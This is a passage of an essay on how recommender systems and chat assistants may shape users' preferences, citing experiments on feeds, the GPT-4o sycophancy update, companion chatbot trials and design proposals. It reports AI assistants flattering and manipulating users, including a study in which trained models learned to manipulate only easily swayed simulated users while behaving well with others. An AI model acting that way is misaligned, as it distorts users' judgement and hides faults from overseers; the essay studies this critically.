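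A longer experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did find an effect. The researchers recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down in each person's feed. Northeastern University reports that people who saw more of these posts ended up about 2 points cooler towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer ended up about 2 points warmer. One of the researchers said users couldn't notice the reranking.

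The two-point change is small, but the experiment lasted only ten days. It randomised what people saw, so the feeds very probably caused the change. But Piccardi and colleagues chose how to alter the ranking themselves. They showed that a ranking can alter people's feelings, and didn't test whether X's own algorithm had learned to alter them because doing so kept people on the site.

Effects don't necessarily build up over time. During the same election, researchers changed the ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months to reduce polarisation. Their index of hostility between parties fell by only 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap between how warmly people rated the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points. People spent about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being.

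The best evidence of a lasting change comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions became more conservative on some questions, including policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between the parties.

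All of these experiments measured attitudes, and some also measured behaviour, such as time spent or accounts followed, but neither is quite the same as taste. A woman may feel cooler towards Republicans without enjoying angry posts any more than she used to, and she may watch posts because the site puts them in front of her. If she keeps following an activist, she may have developed a taste for his posts, or she may just never unfollow anyone.

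An older laboratory study came closer to measuring tastes. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues gave people made-up predictions of how much they would like things such as a television show. Their ratings after watching moved towards the predictions. The predictions may have changed how much people enjoyed the show, or people may only have taken them as a hint about which number to give.

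To test whether a real service can change its users' tastes like the one in the example, an experimenter could randomly assign listeners to several months of A or B, then let everyone choose freely from both. If the B group kept choosing B when A was equally easy to find, their tastes would probably have changed. The experimenter could also play both groups some of each and compare how much each group enjoyed its own music. That would help to show whether the later 9 was really worth more than the earlier 6, but not whether B was great music, such as Beethoven, or cheap filler.

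## Chat assistants that users come to prefer

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT writes a new reply for each user, whereas a music service can only choose among existing tracks. People also ask chat assistants about their jobs, marriages and fears. Companies train these assistants partly on what users approve of, which is an attitude-based target. An assistant can score well by giving people better answers or by giving them answers they merely like. If people who get agreeable answers for months come to expect them, the assistant will also have changed what users approve of, and its makers judge it by that approval.

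As with social media feeds, much of the evidence is only indirectly about what people want. Like the widows near Calcutta, users may give answers that hide their wishes, and a man may open a chat app every night only because nobody else is awake.

### How a thumbs-up turns into flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT trains its models. The model writes replies to a prompt, and the company rates them with several reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. Training then makes highly rated replies more likely. The result depends on the weight the company gives each signal.

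Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles. In this invented example, a candid reply scores 7 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 5. On a second signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the candid reply scores 5 and the flattering one 8. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 6.8 to 5.3. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 6.5 to 6, and training will make the model more flattering though nobody intended it.

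Something similar seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The updated model praised people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

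Before the release, a few users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company released it based on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained of "absurd, unearned praise" after the release and called it manipulation.

The episode shows how users' approval can mislead a company, but it provides little evidence about whether users change, because they had the update for only a few days. Those who liked it in the test presumably already liked praise. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs ratings may have mattered less than this account suggests.

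In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This will help if people tire of flattery or see through it. But if they get used to it, flattery will score well on long-term satisfaction too.

Researchers had already seen the danger in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chat models to get good feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. When only a few users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to target those few and behave well with everyone else, so a company that looked only at typical conversations could miss the problem. Because the simulated users were language models, the study showed that training can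 produce manipulation but not how real people respond to it.

Companies also train preference models to predict which replies people would prefer, and use those predictions as the reward in place of people's own ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested such models on 360 artificial conversations in which a user invited the assistant to take over her judgement, for instance by asking it to decide what she should do. Even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave higher scores to replies that accepted the invitation. The researchers chose conversations that were likely to bring out this fault, so we can't infer how often it happens in ordinary use.

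Training on ratings of single replies doesn't reward an assistant for how a reply affects later ratings, so the assistant has no direct incentive to change a user's tastes. But if users who have grown used to praise start giving candid replies a thumbs-down, training on their ratings will make the next model even more flattering. The least certain step is whether people do grow used to praise.

### A quarrel and an agreeable assistant

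In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often assistants take the user's side. Across 11 leading models, assistants affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster did, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

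They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with an assistant that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeable assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things, than people who talked to the disapproving one. They also rated the quality of its replies 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

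In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute, read a single reply, and wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis of such letters, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint included only one of these two experiments. The journal version adds the other, in which the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. People trusted the reply more when they believed a person had written it, but the reply influenced their view of the dispute about equally either way. Telling users that they are talking to a machine therefore probably won't protect them from this influence.

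These are changes in judgements and stated intentions, plus a little behaviour, namely letters to imaginary people. They aren't evidence of changed preferences, because people generally like to have their views confirmed and presumably did before the experiment. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from flattery. Participants in the live chat rated how much they were in the right at about 5.2 after an agreeable conversation and 4.2 after a critical one. Someone who had talked to nobody might also have said 5.2, which would mean the critical assistant caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

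The experiments also didn't measure whether agreement was bad for the user. An apology might do your sister good and leave you no better off. Any subjectivist can say that an assistant harms you by your own standards if it talks you out of apologising when you badly want her back, but may find no harm to you if you don't care whether you ever see her again. The experiments are better evidence that users approve of responses that are unfair to other people than that they approve of responses that are bad for themselves.

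Even a subjectivist has a reason to discount the high ratings, because they rested partly on a mistake. Participants often described the agreeable assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They wanted an impartial opinion and wrongly thought they had got one.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

It takes repeated sessions to show whether people get used to an assistant. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to one for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the same model using a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to change its manner by degrees. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and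 showed an interest in a relationship. They randomly assigned each participant to one version and to either personal conversations or discussions of British politics.

After the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the warmer versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the colder versions had risen by 0.19.

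Attachment showed the opposite pattern. People with the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster over the month. At the end, they also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after the researchers adjusted for their earlier answers. Yet they felt less and less understood. Their emotional health was no better than that of people with the colder versions. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05), so a sizeable average effect is unlikely. Loneliness and social connection did not clearly differ either.

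People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but the personal conversations may not have hurt them. Kirk and colleagues also studied 1,506 people who had only one conversation. People who discussed personal matters for a month were doing about as well as that group, and people who discussed politics were doing better. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one, but if the comparison is sound, the main drawback of confiding in the assistant was that it took up time in which something else might have helped.

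Kirk and colleagues borrow the contrast between wanting and liking from research on addiction, where people can keep craving a drug they enjoy less and less. They acknowledge that attachment also grows as excitement fades in a good marriage. The difference, they argue, is that people in a good relationship come to feel better understood.

They also found that wanting rose while liking fell for 23.0% of participants, which they treat as a signal that dependence may be forming. But wanting rose for 68.2% of all participants and liking fell for 41.1%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% would show both (0.682 × 0.411), which is more than the 23.0% who did. Comparing the versions is more informative because participants were assigned to them at random. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern.

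Subjectivists will disagree about what the gap means. If a desire is any disposition to go and get something, a woman who keeps returning to an assistant she no longer enjoys gets what she wants every evening, and so benefits. That conclusion is as hard to accept here as it is in Parfit's case of the addictive drug. A better answer is to count only what genuinely attracts her, in Heathwood's sense, which excludes a mere habit of returning. But the trial measured wanting mainly by sadness at parting, and people are usually sad to part from things that attract them, so many of these participants may have grown fond of an assistant that had become a bit less exciting.

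People still found the warmer versions more engaging in the twentieth session. A company that waited a month before asking people how engaging they found each version would still choose the warmer manner, but with less confidence. Over the whole month people found the colder versions just as helpful, so ratings of helpfulness wouldn't have favoured warmth.

The people who came to like the cold versions are an awkward case for anyone who distrusts preferences produced by exposure. They had no other version to talk to in the trial. They may have learned how to use the one they had, as a listener learns to follow a quartet, or they may have made the best of it. Kirk and colleagues take their growing approval as grounds for optimism. They can't justify that optimism by saying the approval was free of adaptation, since it grew through repeated exposure, just as attachment to the warm versions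 did.

This is the best evidence so far that chat assistants change users' preferences, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and compared people's intentions with what they had said before. But the evidence is mostly what people said about themselves, and their behaviour only partly supports it. At the end, participants could choose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44% did. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions but also high for the coldest one, so warmth made no significant difference on average.

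### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a trial of similar length with GPT-4o itself, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

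People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Someone whose boyfriend left her in the second week would probably become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, without either causing the other.

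The randomized comparisons are less worrying. For the same amount of daily use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed. This may be misleading, because the voice group also used the assistant for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4. If an engaging voice makes people dependent by getting them to talk more, comparing people with equal use hides that effect.

Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but also slightly less dependent than open-ended ones did. In the British trial, however, they made people rely on the assistant more. Together, the results make it hard to say that confiding in an assistant generally leads to dependence, though they don't directly contradict each other, because one group chose its own topics and the other had to discuss politics.

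Reported loneliness and dependence changed little on average. Participants' daily use also stayed about the same over the four weeks, averaging 5.3 minutes. If most of them had come to want the chatbot more, they would probably have used it for longer, though perhaps many were only doing the daily task. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't say how a month of using ChatGPT compares with a month without a chatbot.

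### Conversations that users rate highly

Volunteers in a trial may not behave like people who turn to an assistant in a crisis. Sharma and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with that company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They used other Claude models to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. Much like an autonomy condition, this definition uses people's own standards. But it is rarely possible to tell someone's values from a transcript, so the researchers mainly looked for conversations that could disempower the user. In some, a user asked the assistant for every line of a romantic exchange and apparently sent what it wrote.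 In others, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that her family and the intelligence services were conspiring against her.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. The classifications are rough. Over 95% fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, and "mild" is within one level of both "none" and "moderate".

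In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower got a thumbs-up more often than average. This pattern was consistent across topics and held whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users may have liked these conversations for reasons other than the risky parts. Someone who has just shared something deeply personal, for example, may be grateful for almost any reply. We also don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful assistant.

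Users gave approving ratings more often than average even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. They approved much less often when they had let the assistant act or judge for them in a way that went against their values, though this is partly because the researchers recognised many of those cases by the user's regret. The first result shows why a thumbs-up can't detect certain harms, since a man who has come to believe falsely that his colleagues are stalking him thinks the assistant has helped him.

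Like the fox's contempt for the grapes, his approval rests on a false belief, so a subjectivist can discount it. The users who regretted sending messages are an even easier case, because they say they should have trusted their intuition. Neither case is as hard for subjectivists as Jayamma's.

The study covers behaviour and ratings in single conversations, so it can't show whether anyone's preferences changed. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have come to want more direction from the assistant. Or different people may have been using it or giving ratings, or the same people may have become more willing to confide in it.

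### Whether the change lasts

The evidence that assistants cause lasting changes in preference is weak. Kirk and colleagues asked about future companionship at the end of the month of conversations, and Fang and colleagues also stopped at four weeks. Across both trials, the only people researchers questioned long after their last conversation had talked to the assistant just once. A month after that conversation, the assistant's warmth had made no detectable difference to their wish for AI companionship.

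Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week of the British trial, when people knew they were about to lose the assistant. It may soon pass, as sadness at the end of a holiday does for most people. But users of the warmer versions also came to see their assistant as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points on a 100-point scale. They also became somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious, which hadn't happened after a single conversation. These beliefs might outlast the sadness and lead people to return to an assistant later.

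To find out, researchers could run the experiment suggested for the music service with a flattering and a candid assistant, then wait some months before letting everyone choose freely between them. Even then, the researchers wouldn't know what people wanted the chosen assistant for. A thumbs-up mostly records what Kanwal and Tran call short-term wants, which they distinguish from a person's goals, commitments and values. Someone might choose the flattering assistant for company and still go to the candid one for advice before lending her brother money.

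### When GPT-4o disappeared

The people most likely to have changed are those who used one assistant for many months because they wanted to. In August 2025, long after the flattering update was gone, OpenAI introduced a newer model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users objected that the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Some missed how it wrote stories or fitted into their work. Others said it had helped them through illness or loneliness, and that they had lost a friend.

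According to the simplest desire theory, the users had lost something good, because they wanted it, no longer had it and minded losing it. How they came to want it doesn't matter, just as Amy's love of tennis counts even though her parents forced her to play.

But their distress isn't much evidence that GPT-4o had been good for them. In the British trial, the warmer versions made people sadder to part with them but didn't make them healthier or less lonely on average. We should expect some people to grieve for a warm assistant whether or not it helped them.

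The trial also doesn't show that the protesters were wrong about their own lives. It measured averages among people who hadn't chosen their assistant. If one person in fifty had gained half a standard deviation in emotional health and nobody else had gained any, the average would have risen by only 0.01 standard deviations, which the trial couldn't have detected. A housebound man who says he slept better when he had something to talk to at night knows things about his life that no trial measured.

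So the protests may well show both a real loss and an attachment that the assistant produced. Whether losing GPT-4o harmed these users is a different question from whether they would have been better off never using it. Without it, the housebound man might have spent those nights awake and alone, while a woman who gave up her choir to stay in and chat might have had friends by now. She could still miss GPT-4o as much as he does.

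Some users' attachment may be adaptive in the original sense, because they came to prefer an assistant when they had no one else. About a quarter of the conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other support had collapsed. These people may have turned to the assistant because they had lost their friends, or lost touch with friends because they had the assistant. A single conversation can't show which came first, but in either case removing the assistant doesn't give them anyone else to talk to.

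To learn what GPT-4o was worth to the people who still miss it, researchers could give a random half of them access again. After six months, they could compare how the two groups are sleeping and whom they see, and ask those who got it back whether they still want to keep it. This would be more informative than waiting to see whether people get over losing it. Those who stopped missing it might have found something better, or they might have stopped wanting it because they couldn't have it.

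## When a designed system does the adapting

Elster might not have called any of these changes adaptive, since he distinguished adaptation from deliberate manipulation by others. An AI system trained on ratings fits neither description well, because it may steer what people want without anyone intending it to.

Suppose Marta has moved to a new city and uses an app that suggests three things to do each evening. Some are outings, and others are serials to watch at home in the app. She rates every evening out of 10. Half of her outings go well and get 9, and half go badly and get 2, so they average 5.5, while evenings at home reliably get 6. The app learns to suggest whatever raises its average rating. It shows her fewer and fewer outings, and she comes to think that little happens in the city. After a year she gives evenings at home 8, would give outings 2.5, and sincerely says that she isn't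 someone who goes out.

Carroll and colleagues describe Elster's adaptive preferences as changes that a person undergoes without intending to. That describes both Marta and a woman whose husband has spent years persuading her that she has no friends. The husband had a plan, whereas the app's designers only wanted people to enjoy their evenings. Still, the app kept suggesting serials because they raised its score, so Marta's change was not just bad luck.

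In *Power* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that the most effective way to control people is to shape their wants so that they never object. Elster replied that rulers may profit from their subjects' resignation without having caused it. He often complained that social scientists explain things by their benefits without showing how the benefits keep those things going. This link is hard to show for resigned peasants but easy to show for Marta's app, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score. The effect on the score therefore helps explain why Marta changed, though nobody planned it.

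Marta's preference is adaptive on the broad definition, since she has it partly because the alternatives seem unavailable. It is also an induced preference change, because the app's actions caused it. Whether it counts as manipulation may depend on what the designers do next. If they learn how the app affects people and leave it unchanged because the ratings are good, they are similar to the husband.

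### Mill's willing slaves

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill accused men of deliberately educating women into willing obedience for the men's own benefit. He wrote that a man wants the woman closest to him to be "not a forced slave but a willing one". Other masters relied on fear, but a willing wife was less trouble. She also gave her husband an excuse, because her happiness to obey seemed to show that nothing was wrong.

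Mill didn't think the men fully understood what they had done, though. He compares women to a tree that men have grown half in a hothouse and half in the snow. The men then suppose that it grows that way by itself.

The tree fits the app better than the willing slave does. The app's designers look at a year of ratings, see that Marta belongs to a large group of users who prefer to stay in, and think they have discovered a fact about her. They might even commission more serials for people like her.

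### How the app differs from poverty

If the widows of Bengal adapted, they did so because of poverty and custom. Marta's app differs from poverty in four ways, most of which also apply to advertisers, parents and states.

The app has an objective that the change serves, whereas poverty has no objective that is served when a widow stops hoping for a doctor. But some of the changes AI systems cause in people don't serve the system's objective. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites evidence that language models are making people's language more like the models' own. This probably doesn't raise any score, so it is more like picking up an accent. People can also gain from changes in what others want. Advertisers gain when people come to want their products, Nehru thought the British had gained when Indians accepted their subordinate position, and parents gain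 when a child comes to like an early bedtime. But most parents also want the child to do well, which limits what they will do for a quiet evening, and the app has no second aim like this unless its designers add one.

The system also causes an attitude and then treats that attitude as proof of success. An advertiser counts sales but needn't believe that the customers are better off. A government that controls the schools can point to its popularity, and parents can be proud that their son thanks them for the piano lessons they made him take. But the government also sees death rates, and the parents see school reports and a boy who can't sleep, while Marta's app gets only her ratings. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) considers an economy in which AI does much of the thinking. It concludes that the more a system influences what people want, the less their use of it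 shows that it benefits them, so a company should never measure welfare by engagement alone.

The app selects which options Marta sees. Poverty takes options away, whereas the concerts the app leaves out still take place in Marta's city without her hearing of them. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the action a system has learned to take from the structure it acts within, such as how it presents options and asks for feedback. The app learned which three suggestions to make, but people decided that there would be three and no listings page. Parents control even more of what their small children see, and states can censor, but advertisers can rarely hide the alternatives to the products they praise.

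Finally, the app could have acted otherwise, at least in the sense that its designers could have trained it differently. This distinguishes an AI system from poverty or a drought, but not from advertisers, parents, states or the people who keep others poor, including whoever set the wages at Jayamma's kiln.

Parents have all four features to some degree, and most people don't think that raising a child is wrong. Parents differ from the app in more practical ways. They see more than the child's approval, they disagree with other parents, and the child eventually leaves home. One app might push a million people to spend their evenings the same way for as long as they own a phone.

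These features also bear more on whether someone has wronged Marta than on whether she is badly off. If a long illness had kept her at home and left her with the same tastes and evenings, a subjectivist who looks only at her present attitudes would have to say she was doing equally well. The subjectivist replies may still work differently when a designed system did the adapting, because a designer can do things that nobody could do about the past in Bengal.

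### Offering the concert again

Baber thought that most deprived women still preferred better options and would take them if they could. This is much easier to test with an app than in a village. Designers could have the app offer Marta an outing on one evening in ten, chosen at random, regardless of the rating it predicts. If she accepts gladly, she had a latent preference that the app was not satisfying. The test would also lower her average rating only from 8 to 7.45, even if she accepted every time and enjoyed the outings no more than the app expects.

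Someone other than the app should write the offers, because an app that scores better when she stays in could learn to make a concert sound dull. A refusal is also hard to interpret. The colleagues who invited her out last spring have stopped asking, so an evening out now isn't the same as the option she lost. But if a friend invites her to something she used to love, and she has time to think and still says no, she has probably stopped wanting to go. A designer who relies on latent preferences can then do nothing more for her.

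### Who supplies the information

A designer could instead aim at what Marta would want if she knew more and reasoned well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It suits people who are still finding out what they like. But when someone's preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the new ones are no better informed than the old, so the designer can't decide which to satisfy from information alone.

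In Marta's case it would help a little, because she falsely believes that nothing happens in her city. Kanwal and Tran would forbid a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that a person's preferences depend on. This rule would apply to the app, and it should apply to most preferences that adapted because the alternatives only *seemed* unavailable.

The rule doesn't stop a system from choosing which truths to present. The app could remind Marta of the parties she left early, or of the two people she met at them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. A system that persuasive might lead her to either conclusion without saying anything false. A designer would have to let her get facts from elsewhere, and would still have to decide which facts matter.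 *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that when we try to correct preferences, the preferences themselves don't determine what counts as "full information".

More ambitious idealisation makes the problem worse. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligent system would do what humanity would want if people were wiser, knew more and had longer to deliberate. *Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses this proposal but doesn't assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint. If Marta could become a contented homebody or a contented host depending on how her thinking went, a system that guided her thinking would partly determine which she became.

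### Asking whether she is glad

A designer could apply Bruckner's test by asking Marta at the end of the year whether, on reflection, she is glad of how things went. Kanwal and Tran make such a test precise by measuring how dissatisfied a person would be with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at a final time *T*, and requiring this to stay below a limit.

The result depends on when *T* is. Suppose Marta's dissatisfaction is 5 after two months, when she still misses company, and 1 after a year, and the limit is 2. The app fails if someone asks her in March and passes if they wait until January. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, and mention asking over a longer period instead. That would pick up Marta's early regrets, but also the early regrets of people who learn the violin.

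It would be better to ask Marta whether she endorses how the change came about. Colburn tested for covert influence by asking whether a preference could survive the person's knowing what explains it. An app can keep a record of what it showed its user, whereas Jayamma's mother kept no record of what she taught her daughter. The designers could tell Marta that the app showed her 40 of the 2,000 events in her city last year because her ratings for evenings at home were steadier. If she is annoyed to learn this and books a ticket, asking her will have done some good.

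She may also shrug and start another episode. The app has influenced how much she minds such things, as well as which evenings she likes. So a designer should treat regret as a reason to change the app, but not treat its absence as proof that the app is fine.

### Accepting the new Marta

Some subjectivists would say that Marta's new preferences are as good as anyone's, and that satisfying them benefits her. On this view, anything wrong with the app must be that it deceived her or overrode what she wanted before. This explanation is promising, because Marta told the app when she signed up that she hoped to get to know people, and it trained her out of wanting that.

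A designer who takes this view should be honest about what the app does, record what people ask for, and not let the app drop a request just because the person who made it now wants it less. People do abandon their own plans, and an app that held Marta to an old wish for ever would be a nuisance, but she should decide to abandon it herself, after someone has reminded her of it.

This reply helps least with people who had no earlier wish. A girl who has used such an app since she was six may never have asked for friends, and the app may never have told her anything false. She is like the woman whose family taught her that she needed no schooling. A subjectivist could still compare her life with the one she would otherwise have had, as Heathwood does, and the company could collect evidence that Sen lacked. It could assign some families a version that suggests more outings, and see years later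 which children got more of what they wanted. But the children who used the original version might do better on this measure if it gave them strong desires that were easy to satisfy.

### Scoring her friendships instead

An objective theorist can avoid these difficulties by scoring the app only on whether Marta has friends, is healthy and learns things. Changing what she approves of would not then raise its score. None of the subjectivist replies gives such direct protection.

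The app still has to measure friendship. If it counts the messages Marta sends, it may learn to get her to send a lot of birthday greetings. *Solipsistic Superintelligence* gives the general reason, which is that a measure tends to become a poor guide to the goal once a system optimises for it. Asking Marta how close she feels to her friends would be more informative, but the app could then again raise its score by changing her attitudes, for example by persuading her that the man who delivers her groceries is a close friend. So an objective target protects her only to the extent that the evidence for meeting it doesn't depend on her own reports.

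A designer might follow Nussbaum and aim at capability, so that Marta has real opportunities to meet people, whether or not she takes them. This respects her, but an app that offered her ten outings a week would count as a success even if it had first made her not want to go on any of them.

Someone also has to specify the goods. *Position* (2026) proposes a floor of objective goals that people across cultures already broadly accept, with room for cultural differences above it. It describes these goals as the values people aspire to, rather than the preferences they reveal. This is a reasonable way to avoid leaving the choice of goods to an engineer. But it justifies the floor partly by what people endorse, so systems that changed enough people's aspirations could eventually change the floor. This would be much slower and more visible than changing how Marta likes to spend her evenings.

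Ruan's list covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. It sets minimum levels, and gains in one dimension can't make up for falling below the minimum in another. Ruan says that any such theory must include an account of who sets the dimensions, weights and minimum levels, and wants the people affected to take part and be able to challenge the result. An atheist might challenge the spiritual dimension. The company that makes the app would presumably want relationships with the characters in its serials to count as relationships. These are serious problems, but people would argue about them openly, whereas nobody at Marta's company ever decided that she should stay in.

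### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to avoid choosing between Marta's old and new preferences. They argue that matching a person's preferences suits only narrow tasks, and that a system with a broader job should follow the standards appropriate to its role. A general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. In their view, everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards.

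This could work as it does in human jobs. A newspaper editor who left concerts out of the listings because readers seemed happier at home would be bad at her job, even if the readers were content. If Marta's app is a guide to the city, it should show her what is on, and a designer can check whether it does without knowing her tastes. Roles also help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though their ratings were identical, because people expect a personal trainer to push them a little but don't expect a news feed to turn them into conspiracy theorists.

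Some AI systems do jobs that have no settled standards. An assistant that a lonely man talks to every night is partly a friend, partly a nurse and partly a product. People can also adapt to the role itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have given Jayamma a say in what a good wife does, but she might well have used it to defend doing all the cooking. In the same way, people who have grown used to flattery could agree that a good assistant flatters. Negotiating the standards before most people have adapted, and letting later users reopen them, would make the standards depend less on what people have come to expect from any one system.

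### Which changes of mind to follow

Other researchers want systems to follow a person's legitimate changes of mind and ignore other changes. This requires telling the two apart, which is hard even when no system is trying to influence anyone. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared in every session.

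When people saw the same comparison again, they changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some people took fewer facts about the patients into account as time went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or got bored, and their choices look much the same either way.

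The extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* says that the right technique depends on why people's answers changed. If they thought again, a system should give their latest answers more weight. If they were tired, it should use a method that tolerates random errors. The answers were about allocating kidneys to strangers, so they don't show how fast people's views of their own good change. But they do give designers a reason not to blame a system for every change in its users. To find out what effect Marta's app had on her, we would have to compare her with similar people who used a different version.

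That comparison would identify what caused the change, but not whether the change was good. Sharma and colleagues needed a rule for judging this in their study of conversations with Claude, so they counted a new moral view as genuine learning if the user reflected on what the assistant said, integrated it thoughtfully, and felt that the view represented her own values. This rule is sensible for sorting transcripts, but a transcript of one conversation won't show whether months of earlier influence produced that feeling.

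Edelman and colleagues think that systems should record more than preferences. A preference ranking looks the same whether a woman puts her career first out of ambition or because of pressure from others. They propose "thick models of value", which represent what people care about and why. Such models might distinguish a change that a person would endorse after further thought from drift or manipulation. One of their examples is an assistant that learns that a user asking about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

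A model like that would have served Marta well. It would have recorded that she wanted to get to know people, and it would not have counted an evening with a serial towards that, however highly she rated it. If she later said she preferred solitude, the assistant could ask what had changed. Her answer might be a reason connected to something she cares about, such as "I've found that I write better alone", or a mistake, such as "there's nothing on anyway".

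But people can learn to give good reasons for what they have come to like, and an assistant that talks to them every day could supply those reasons. Some good changes don't follow from anything a person cared about before. A man who never wanted children and then adopts his orphaned niece may have had no earlier reason that explains how he feels now. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change. Edelman and colleagues also admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

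### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose a target that combines objective goods with satisfied preferences. A system should pursue it only in ways that meet further constraints, including those on factual error and later endorsement.

Their constraint on influence compares a person's expected preferences under the system with the preferences the person would have under some baseline. The gap between them must never exceed a cap, and the sum of the gaps over time must not exceed a budget. Suppose that Marta's liking for outings would have stayed at 5.5 without the app, and that with it the gap grows by a quarter of a point a month, reaching 3 points after a year. The monthly gaps add up to 9 after eight months and 11.25 after nine, so a budget of 10 would stop the app in the ninth month.

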